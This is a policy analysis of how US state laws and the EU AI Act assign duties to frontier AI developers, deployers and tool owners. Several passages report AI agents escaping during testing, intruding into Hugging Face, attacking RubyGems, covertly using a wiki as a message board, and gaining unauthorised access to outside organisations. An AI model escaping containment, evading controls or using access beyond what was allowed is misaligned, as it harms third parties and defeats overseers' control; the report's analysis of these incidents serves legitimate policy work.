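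Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and, when it releases a model, publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses. It may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. A large developer must also follow its own published safety framework, review it every year and justify any major change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must also give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously, update them monthly on their reports, and share the reports with its directors at least every quarter.

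The civil penalties apply only to large developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis (2025). A smaller frontier developer that publishes no report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it, although employees can sue over retaliation.

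New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute, but amendments signed in March 2026 replaced that test with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

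As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to register with the state and share the cost of supervision. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. An office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor, will oversee the developers. Registration has opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and on 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law.

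Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues hope to replace. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with any necessary redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

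| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million including affiliates | The same | The same |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
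| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that states would define training compute differently, so a model covered in one state would not be covered in another. The three laws use almost the same words, though regulators and courts could still interpret them differently.

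The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a law can identify the right company and still give it too narrow a duty. OpenAI meets both of SB 53's tests, but the state concluded that the intrusion was not a critical safety incident under the law, which limits the term to four kinds of event. The first two, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

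Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Pho that this gap was a mistake. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has nevertheless opened a formal investigation into the intrusion, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A lower reporting threshold would have brought the intrusion to the state's attention without changing which companies SB 53 covers.

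### Who answers for risk inside the company

The EU has gone further into the internal organisation of companies, although its trigger is a model. A provider with one systemic-risk model can follow the Code of Practice, which asks it to give particular people responsibility for the risks from its models. The Code separates four jobs:

- A committee of the board, such as a risk committee, oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk.
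- Executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their own work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and may not also run research or products.
- An internal auditor or similar person checks whether the arrangements work and reports to the board or another independent body.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. It should avoid incentives for excessive risk-taking and make it safe for employees to raise concerns.

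A risk officer with no responsibility for a test has less reason to explain away an alert than a head of research under pressure to finish it, and could compare the alert with what another team saw a month earlier. Nobody can know whether having such an officer would have stopped OpenAI's agents. Risk officers can also miss things, and the Code cannot guarantee that the chief executive will listen to them.

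American states give companies more freedom to design their own governance structure. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance, but doesn't specify who should be responsible for what. Illinois will have an outside auditor assess whether the company has appointed senior staff to carry out its framework and given them enough authority.

The AI Act's model trigger applies to providers that put a model on the market, so a company that used its only powerful model in-house could argue that it had no duties under the Act. SB 53 would cover that company once it began training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it once it planned to spend enough.

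### Splitting the company

A developer could try to avoid a trigger based on company size by splitting up. For example, the owners of a business that spends $1.8 billion a year on AI could divide it into three companies that each spend $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with this kind of evasion. Courts can hold owners responsible for a sham company's debts, bankruptcy judges can combine the assets of related companies, and labour law can treat several companies as one employer. Under banking law, it matters whether the same people control several companies. Evasion would also be easy to notice, because so few companies can build the most advanced models.

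SB 53 counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediate companies. If a laboratory earns $40 million and a sister company that sells its models earns $600 million, the law counts $640 million.

The rule is less clear for compute. Suppose one subsidiary uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and another then uses 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning for the same model. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, and neither subsidiary has done so. The affiliate rule combines only their revenues. A court would probably disregard such an obvious arrangement, but New York and Illinois make it easier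 to treat the subsidiaries as one developer, because they define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Their wording could also cover two independent companies that train a model together.

Control is harder to judge when a large technology company finances a smaller laboratory. The company might own a fifth of the laboratory, supply all its computing power and be its largest customer without formally controlling it. American banking law treats ownership of 25% of any class of voting shares as control, and regulators can find control below that level if the owner has enough influence. SB 53 sets no percentage. If the technology company is not an affiliate, its revenue does not count under the law, and the laboratory may have little revenue of its own.

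### Large budgets and small revenues

A revenue test can miss a very large developer. Imagine a start-up that has raised $3 billion, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, but has no product yet. Because it has no sales, SB 53 treats it as an ordinary frontier developer. It doesn't need a safety framework, faces no civil penalties and doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it releases the model. It also doesn't have to send assessments of its in-house use of the model to the state, even though in-house use is the main source of risk from a company with no product.

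Both Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger and the original RAISE Act would cover this start-up. According to JD Supra, the original Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. It also covered models distilled from a larger one if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. By adopting California's test, New York simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states, but gave up the part of its law best suited to covering laboratories without customers.

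Revenue does have advantages. Companies already report it to tax authorities and auditors, and it is much harder to dispute than the boundary between AI research and ordinary engineering. It also indicates whether a company can afford the duties. The California Legislature wanted the "large" category to cover "well-resourced" frontier developers, a term that fits the start-up with $3 billion in the bank better than the revenue test does.

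The test also reacts slowly because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that earns $100 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, even if it released its most dangerous model in early 2027. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test avoids most of this delay by counting planned spending as well as the previous year's. A legislator could keep the revenue test and also count a frontier developer as large if it met theirs. This would cover the start-up without affecting a small company that only uses AI.

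### Foreign developers and open weights

State laws can apply to foreign companies, but it is harder for a state to establish how large those companies are. The RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the developer is based. To apply it to a private company in Beijing, the state would need to find out how much compute and revenue the company had, and would have little ability to inspect its offices. A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which New York might struggle to collect if the developer had no assets in the United States.

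Foreign models can also fall below the thresholds. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, observed that SB 53 would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Tests by CAISI had found those models far more vulnerable than similar American ones to hijacking and to attempts to get around their safeguards. The compute threshold is partly responsible for this gap, but a trigger based on the developer's size could also miss such models if the developer had a modest budget.

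Suppose a New York company downloads a foreign model and sells access to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only host, use or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The New York company therefore has no duties under the law, and the state cannot in practice enforce any duties the foreign developer may have. Making the host responsible for everything would be unfair if it could not inspect how the model was trained. A law could still require a large host to check who rents its computers and to respond when someone uses them for an attack.

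Open weights cause difficulties even when the developer is American, because the developer loses control of the model on release. Good internal governance matters most before then, since the decision to release open weights may be the last one that the law can influence. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model.

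### When small companies can build dangerous models

A company trigger works best while only a few rich companies can build dangerous models. The eight-person security firm that fine-tuned an open model to find software flaws falls below every threshold in this section. Even if the original model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the firm is not a frontier developer under SB 53, because it didn't use that much compute itself. Lowering the revenue threshold would not help, because a threshold low enough to cover the firm would also cover almost every software company.

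California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. A trigger based on developer size could miss such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this objection perhaps more concerning than evasion, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to it.

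They consider some partial answers. If only a manageable number of smaller companies could build models that, for example, help with biological weapons, legislators could write a second trigger based on the company to cover them. But they doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. The government could instead restrict who may own or use powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. An open-weight model fits on a portable drive, so enforcing the restriction could require searching private computers.

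Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about defence. They want society to invest heavily in making power grids, hospitals and other essential services harder to attack, partly by using the most advanced models. The companies that build those models would then become even more important to public safety, and an error in one of their products could weaken many defences at once. They conclude that a law for large developers would still be necessary but would no longer be enough.

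## Dividing duties among developer, integrator, deployer and user

A law aimed at large developers covers only one of the parties behind most agents. When a small firm uses an agent to rank job applications, one company trained the model, another built the agent, and a third may run the website where the agent looks up candidates. Each could prevent some kinds of harm, but none sees the whole task. Whatever triggers a law, its drafters still have to decide which duties each party should have.

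### Five parties behind one agent

Suppose a software company builds an office agent on another company's model and sells it for handling invoices, letters and calendars. A firm buys the agent, and its office manager tells it to read job applications, look up the candidates on a professional networking site and name the ten best.

Under the EU AI Act, the developer is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the agent, and the firm is a deployer. The owner of the networking site has no role of its own, and neither does the office manager, because she uses the agent under the firm's authority. The European Union's amending regulation still requires the firm to support its staff's AI literacy. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) similarly divides the chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, leaving out the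 site's owner and the employee.

| Party | What it knows | What it can change | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model performs in tests, but not which tools and tasks customers will give it | The model's training and safeguards, and who has access | Information for companies that build on the model; safety duties if the model poses systemic risk |
| Software company (integrator) | The agent's design, but not each customer's tasks | Tools, approval steps, refusals and logs | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; the high-risk requirements if the agent's purpose includes a listed use |
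| Owner of the networking site | Its own data, and perhaps that a visitor is automated | Who can see which profiles | If the agent is high-risk, a written agreement with its provider |
| Firm (deployer) | The vacancy, the applicants and how far it relies on the ranking | Which accounts the agent can use, and who checks its work | Support for AI literacy; the duties in Article 26 if the agent is high-risk |
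| Office manager | Her exact instruction and the reason for it | The goal, and whether to accept the result | Nothing |

The office manager knows the most about the task but has no duties under the Act. The developer could train the model to treat career gaps more fairly for every customer, but it doesn't know about this vacancy.

Supervision is also divided. If the developer had built the agent itself, the AI Office would supervise both the agent and the model. The firm deploying the agent would still come under its national authority, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the provider's corporate group.

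### What Article 26 requires of the firm

If the software company had advertised its agent for hiring, the agent would be high-risk, and the firm would have the duties in Article 26 from 2 December 2027. This year's amendment left those duties unchanged. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the text on the Commission's help site for the Act, requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and anyone who uses one to help decide about people must tell those people.

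If the firm has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the agent and tell both the authority and the provider or distributor. If the firm identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the authority.

The firm must also make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only as far as it controls the data and the logs. An agent that searches a networking site chooses much of its own input, and the software company may hold the logs on its own servers. The firm's duties therefore shrink as the agent and the software company take over more of the work. A drafter could prevent this for logs by requiring the provider to give every deployer a copy.

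### How a customer becomes a provider

The role of provider can pass from one company to another. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the text as amended in July 2026, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of these things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. For example, a payroll company might sell another company's recruitment agent under its own logo. The two companies can still divide the obligations differently by contract.
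- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. Broadly, this means making a change that the original provider did not plan for in its compliance assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

It is hard to say what counts as a substantial modification of an AI agent, because the agent's behaviour can change as its memory fills up or a connected tool changes, without anyone deciding to modify it. Nannini, Smith and colleagues call this behavioural drift in *AI Agents under EU Law* (2026), and conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems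 under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE).

### One instruction from the office manager

The agent in the earlier example was sold for invoices, letters and calendars. The software company's website, contracts and instructions consistently exclude recruitment and every other high-risk use, so the agent is not high-risk when the firm buys it. The office manager then asks it for the ten best applicants. Nobody has changed the code, and she may not realise that her request matters legally.

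*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), another CERRE paper, concludes that deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would probably change its intended purpose and make the deployer its provider. Article 25 expressly mentions general-purpose systems whose purpose has been changed by someone other than the provider. The deployer could object that the Act defines intended purpose as the use the *provider* intends, which a customer cannot change by typing a request, but on that reading the Article 25 rule would rarely apply.

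If Schnurr is right, the firm now has all the duties of a high-risk provider, including assessing whether the agent complies. The amended Act allows small companies simpler documentation and quality management, but these simplifications don't give the firm information about how another company trained the model or tested the agent.

The firm therefore needs the software company's help. Under Article 25, the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the new one. Under the 2026 amendment, this cooperation includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted technical access for testing.

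A first provider is exempt from the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The software company has specified this, so the firm has a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them.

The same problem would arise for many general-purpose agents under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification. If an agent's maker does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent is high-risk from the start and the firm using it is only a deployer. If the maker excludes them, that exclusion probably ends the maker's duty to cooperate. The new list of duties is likely to be more useful to companies that rebrand or modify an already high-risk system, or that find a high-risk use for a narrow product whose maker never mentioned such uses.

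The exception makes sense because a company that tries to keep its product out of hiring should not have to support every customer who ignores its terms. A drafter could keep the exception but limit it to agents that refuse forbidden tasks or at least warn the user. The office manager would then have learned about the problem before the firm became a provider.

### The tool that the agent finds for itself

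Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must also agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give. This requirement does not apply to people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model.

A written agreement is practical for a database that the software company connects before selling the agent, but much less so for a website that the agent chooses while it runs. Schnurr points out that the website's owner may not know the site is contributing to a high-risk system, and that free services typically have no open-source licence, so the exemption would not cover them.

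Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that contract directly with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each would obtain what it needs from its own suppliers. A supplier could also exclude high-risk uses in its terms, unless its conduct showed that it had accepted them. This would spare thousands of ordinary websites from rules meant for high-risk AI. But the networking site would have no duties under Article 25, even if somebody lost an interview because of an outdated profile. The series that includes Schnurr's paper received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supply services of the kind that agents use. CERRE states, however, that its members are not responsible for the contents.

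### Why agents fit these roles badly

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They argue that the Act treats models and systems as fixed objects with risks that are identifiable in advance. An agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it has and what it may do with them. For example, connecting the office agent to the firm's bank account makes it more dangerous, but doesn't make it high-risk under the Act if it still only pays invoices.

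AI agents can create what has been called a "many-hands problem", in which so many parties shape what an agent does that none of them has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. The Act expects companies that use a model to manage risks with the help of information from its developer. But the developer cannot foresee every combination of tools, and the deployer may lack the technical means to monitor or override the agent. When agents from several companies interact, nobody may have enough information to understand the result. Reporting an incident is also difficult, because the provider's duty to report depends on a causal link to its system or model, and the cause may lie in the model, a tool or the customer's settings.

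The third problem is supervision. Much of what authorities know about an agent comes from company reports made before it goes on sale, and its behaviour may change afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues put the AI Office's staff at 125 in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks, while METR had 30 people working mainly on the risks of advanced agents. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information companies already have to report in the AI Office or another central body, and monitoring how agents behave in use.

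The clearest gap in the Act's roles is that they do not cover the owners of tools. Better guidance could clarify when the firm becomes a provider, but it could not make a networking site a provider of AI. The objection that the roles are fixed is less convincing, because Article 25 exists to transfer the provider role when somebody changes a system or its use. In the office manager's case, the Act does reassign responsibility, but to a firm that cannot carry it out.

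### The case for keeping the existing roles

Every agent has someone who built it, someone who supplied it and someone who set it to work, so a law that gives duties to those people does not need a new category for agents. Nannini and colleagues show that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. They regard the lack of a separate definition of agents as deliberate, because without one legislators do not have to rewrite the law whenever developers change how they build these systems.

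The existing roles also distinguish the relevant companies, with separate obligations for the model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer. Nannini and colleagues argue that the rules that apply depend on an agent's field, its actions and the people whose rights it affects. A provider should therefore begin by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

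A new legal role for agents would also require a definition of "agent". Companies would argue over whether a chatbot with a search tool counts as one, and some would remove a feature to fall outside the definition. Most of the present uncertainty concerns contracts, modification and the exchange of information, which the AI Office can address with guidelines and model contract terms. It may also be right for the law to keep a high-risk agent off the market if nobody can trace how its behaviour has changed.

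This argument is strong where contracts connect the parties, because each can find the others, but someone outside those contracts usually can't. A shop that receives an order from an agent may have no way to learn who deployed it, and Hugging Face announced July's intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. The Act may have assigned duties to the right people in such cases, but the person harmed does not know whom to contact.

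### Registers, identifiers and activity records

Some proposals would require identification for the AI agent itself. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares agents with corporations. A company that does business in an American state has to register a name and an address for legal papers, so a customer can sue it without tracking down its shareholders. Hadfield argues that highly autonomous agents acting in markets need public, durable and traceable identification too. If the law made users or developers liable for what agents do, it would have to link each agent publicly to an accountable person or business.

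Registration could also work as an off-switch for agents that break the law. If anyone dealing with an agent had to check its registration, lawful businesses would stop dealing with the agent once an authority revoked that registration. The authority would not need access to the computer the agent runs on.

For this to work, the agent has to present an identifier. A mattress order could include a number that identifies the company behind the assistant. A criminal's agent would leave the number out or use a browser as a person would, so websites would have to turn away visitors they could not identify. Some people might then have to prove they are human.

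Investigators need an activity record to find out what an agent did, because a register and an identifier show only who is responsible for it. For the office agent, the record could list the instruction, each website the agent opened, the data it received and anything a person approved. An investigator could then see whether the office manager told the agent to penalise career gaps or the agent did so without being told.

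How much privacy people lose depends on the design. A register of companies reveals little about individuals, while a public register of everyone with a personal agent would reveal much more. A permanent identifier would let shops and websites combine a person's purchases and searches into a profile. Agents could instead use a different number for each site, and a registrar could reveal the owner only if a court ordered it. However, the registrar's database would attract hackers. Activity records are the most intrusive, because the office agent's records would contain 200 people's applications. Recording that the agent opened a file, without copying the contents, would protect the applicants but might leave too little evidence to explain the ranking.

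Governments have adopted parts of these proposals. Hadfield reports that China registers algorithms and chatbots and the United States had no AI-specific registration scheme. New York has since opened a register of large frontier developers, and Illinois will require registration too. The EU's database will list high-risk systems. None of these schemes gives each running agent an identifier that a shop could check.

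The EU's transparency rules do a little of what an identifier would do, since they require that people be told they are dealing with AI, though not who sent it. The EU has gone further with activity records, since Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control.

### Suing whoever caused the harm

Civil liability can apply to people whom no regulatory trigger covers, because a court can ask who caused the harm and whether that person was careless or supplied a defective product. The eight-person security firm that put a dangerous model online might have to compensate the clinic whose booking system a criminal shut down, even though the firm was below every threshold for developers.

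The AI Act gives individuals no right to sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, but other laws do. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage from unlawful processing, and a rejected job applicant can bring a discrimination claim against the employer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective agent injures someone or damages their property, they can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The maker of a defective component may also be liable.

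When several companies are liable under the directive, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. This spares the victim much of the many-hands problem, because she doesn't have to work out how much of the harm came from the model and how much from the tools. However, the directive does not compensate businesses, and people cannot claim for discrimination, a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss alone. The clinic and the women with career gaps would need other legal grounds.

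Legislators could go further and make one party strictly liable, meaning responsible without proof of fault. Hadfield considers strict liability for either the user who deploys an agent or the developer of the underlying model. Holding users liable would encourage them to limit what an agent may do, but they might pay for flaws they could not have seen. If developers were liable instead, the cost would fall on the company best able to improve the model, but that company might also pay for a customer's reckless instructions.

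Hadfield thinks that agents may eventually have to become legal persons, able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Tracing every transaction to the people behind it is costly, and it may be unreasonable to hold someone responsible for another's unforeseeable actions. Such agents would need assets or insurance to pay claims, because otherwise a company could give its riskiest work to an agent that couldn't pay. Identifying the firm is simpler for agents like the one in the office, which run on an account that the firm pays for.

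A lawsuit also depends on the victim discovering the harm and proving its cause. The women the agent ranked near the bottom may never learn that software was involved, and a company with no activity records may be unable to show what happened. The security firm also can't pay for more damage than its assets and insurance cover. Compulsory insurance would raise that limit and give insurers a reason to ask what an agent can do before they cover it, but the damage from an attack on many hospitals at once could still exceed any policy a firm with eight employees could afford.

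## Testing every trigger on the same five cases

A lawsuit comes after the harm, so a drafter still needs a trigger that imposes a duty beforehand. Each kind of trigger does well on the examples its supporters choose. It is fairer to test all six on the same five cases: the health details sent to a mattress shop, the ranked job applicants, the Hugging Face intrusion, the espionage campaign and the fine-tuned open model.

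Each cell in the table below gives the answers to three questions, in order. Does the trigger impose a duty related to this harm? Does that duty apply before the harm happens? Does it fall on someone able to prevent the harm? A single "No" means the answer to the first question is no, so the other two don't arise.

The answers depend on the wording of the law, so each row assumes one version. The personal data row uses the GDPR, the compute row uses the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the intended use row uses the AI Act's high-risk list, and the developer size row uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion a year. The training data row assumes a law on models trained on cyberattack material, and the capability row assumes a law on models that score above a set level on a hacking test. The table treats each rule as if it applied wherever and whenever the case happened.

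| Trigger | 1. Health details | 2. Job applicants | 3. Hugging Face | 4. Espionage | 5. Open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Yes / yes / yes | Yes / yes / yes | Perhaps / yes / partly | Yes / yes / partly | Yes / yes / partly |
| Training data | No | No | Perhaps / yes / yes | Perhaps / yes / yes | Yes / yes / yes |
| Training compute | No | No | Perhaps / yes / yes | Yes / yes / yes | Perhaps / yes / partly |
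| Tested capability | No | No | Yes / no / yes | Perhaps / yes / yes | Yes / perhaps / yes |
| Intended use | No | Yes / yes / partly | No | No | No |
| Developer size | No | No | Yes / yes / yes | Yes / yes / yes | Perhaps / yes / partly |

### Close and surprising results

The GDPR is the only trigger with some relevance to all five cases. But in the last three its duties fall mainly on the victims, because organisations have to keep personal data secure. Hugging Face had to protect any personal data in its customers' datasets, and the clinic had to protect its patients' bookings, but neither could influence how somebody else tested or trained a model.

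Even the mattress case depends on a company running the assistant. If the woman ran an open model on her own laptop, the household exemption would apply to her. Only the shop would have duties, and they would begin only after it received the note.

Intended use does surprisingly badly, given that recruitment is one of the uses it was designed to cover. Its third answer is only "partly" because a maker that excludes recruitment from the agent's intended uses probably leaves the duties with the firm, which cannot test the model. The GDPR applies to the firm either way, but it doesn't require anyone to check the agent for bias before it goes on sale.

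The answer in the compute and size rows is "No" for the same applicants even if the agent runs on one of the world's largest models. The model's developer would then have duties, but these concern large-scale risks and not one firm's shortlist.

Training data is the only trigger that gets three clear yeses for the open model. A rule on cyberattack material would cover the eight-person security firm as soon as it began fine-tuning, regardless of its size. The rule would also cover every security firm that trained such a model and kept it private. It would miss Moonshot's filtered model, which is still good at hacking. The answers for Hugging Face and the espionage campaign are "perhaps" because they depend on what OpenAI and Anthropic put into their training data.

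In the Hugging Face case, a capability trigger would come too late because the agents escaped during the test that would have triggered the duties. A drafter could avoid this by imposing the duties until the developer shows that its model lacks the capability. In the espionage case, the result depends largely on the score required to trigger the duties. Claude Code did most of the work, but the attackers got into only a few of about thirty targets, so the model might not have reached the required score on a demanding test.

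The compute and developer-size triggers lead to nearly the same results, because the companies that train the largest models also spend the most. They differ in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's budget brings it under the size trigger whatever it does with a prototype, but the EU's compute-based duties may not cover a model that never reached the market.

### What the AI Office did

The European Commission's AI Office has been dealing with this problem since the summer. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July 2026, and the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out what it can do since then:

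- It can demand documents and information, and fine a provider for false, incomplete or misleading answers.
- It can evaluate a model, or have experts evaluate it, and require access for this purpose.
- It can order a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
- It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

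The Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with a provider before ordering it to do anything. During the dialogue, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August governs evaluations and fines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how providers give technical access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts.

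The Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. Cornelißen relays one account that most of the recipients were not already in informal contact with the Office, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were in the first round.

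More incidents came to light in September. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. On 11 September researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, which distributes code for the programming language Ruby. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the attack (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

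The Commission took a sharper tone the same day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that providers should get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had by then begun testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel about loss-of-control incidents. It also sent requests for information that month to OpenAI, about the Hugging Face intrusion, and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. The Office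 asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

Uuk notes that the November questions asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the changes the companies have made since, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

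In its first four months of enforcement, the Office asked these two companies many questions but announced no order or fine against either. That pace is fairly normal for an investigation but slow compared with an agent that can break into a company in days. The Office also depends heavily on what the companies tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as compute use.

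### Which trigger gave the EU jurisdiction

Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer such models there. The extra safety duties depend on systemic-risk status, which usually follows from training compute. Of the six triggers, compute therefore did the most to give the Office grounds for questions. The Office did not have to show that the agents had handled personal data or that hacking was among the models' intended uses.

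A "yes" for coverage in the table also doesn't show whether a particular incident triggers a particular duty. A provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), includes a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. This threshold is much lower than the one in California's SB 53, but the Act doesn't say how much harm to property is serious.

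OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. For example, if an agent copied private code and damaged nothing, a company could argue that there was no serious harm to property. If the stolen files included personal data, the part of the definition about fundamental rights might apply instead. The duty to report could then depend on personal data, even though the case came under the Act because of compute.

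The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for companies. It has published a template and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### Models used only inside a company

OpenAI's two models were in different legal positions. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release in July, but OpenAI's own account gives the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model", as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. It is an open question whether the AI Act covers such a model. Pistillo (2025) analyses the question most fully in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*.

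The duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, but the Act also covers AI *systems* that a company puts into service, including those it supplies for its own use in the EU. An in-house agent is such a system, and it contains a model. Under one of the Act's recitals, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than reading "market" to include a company's internal use.

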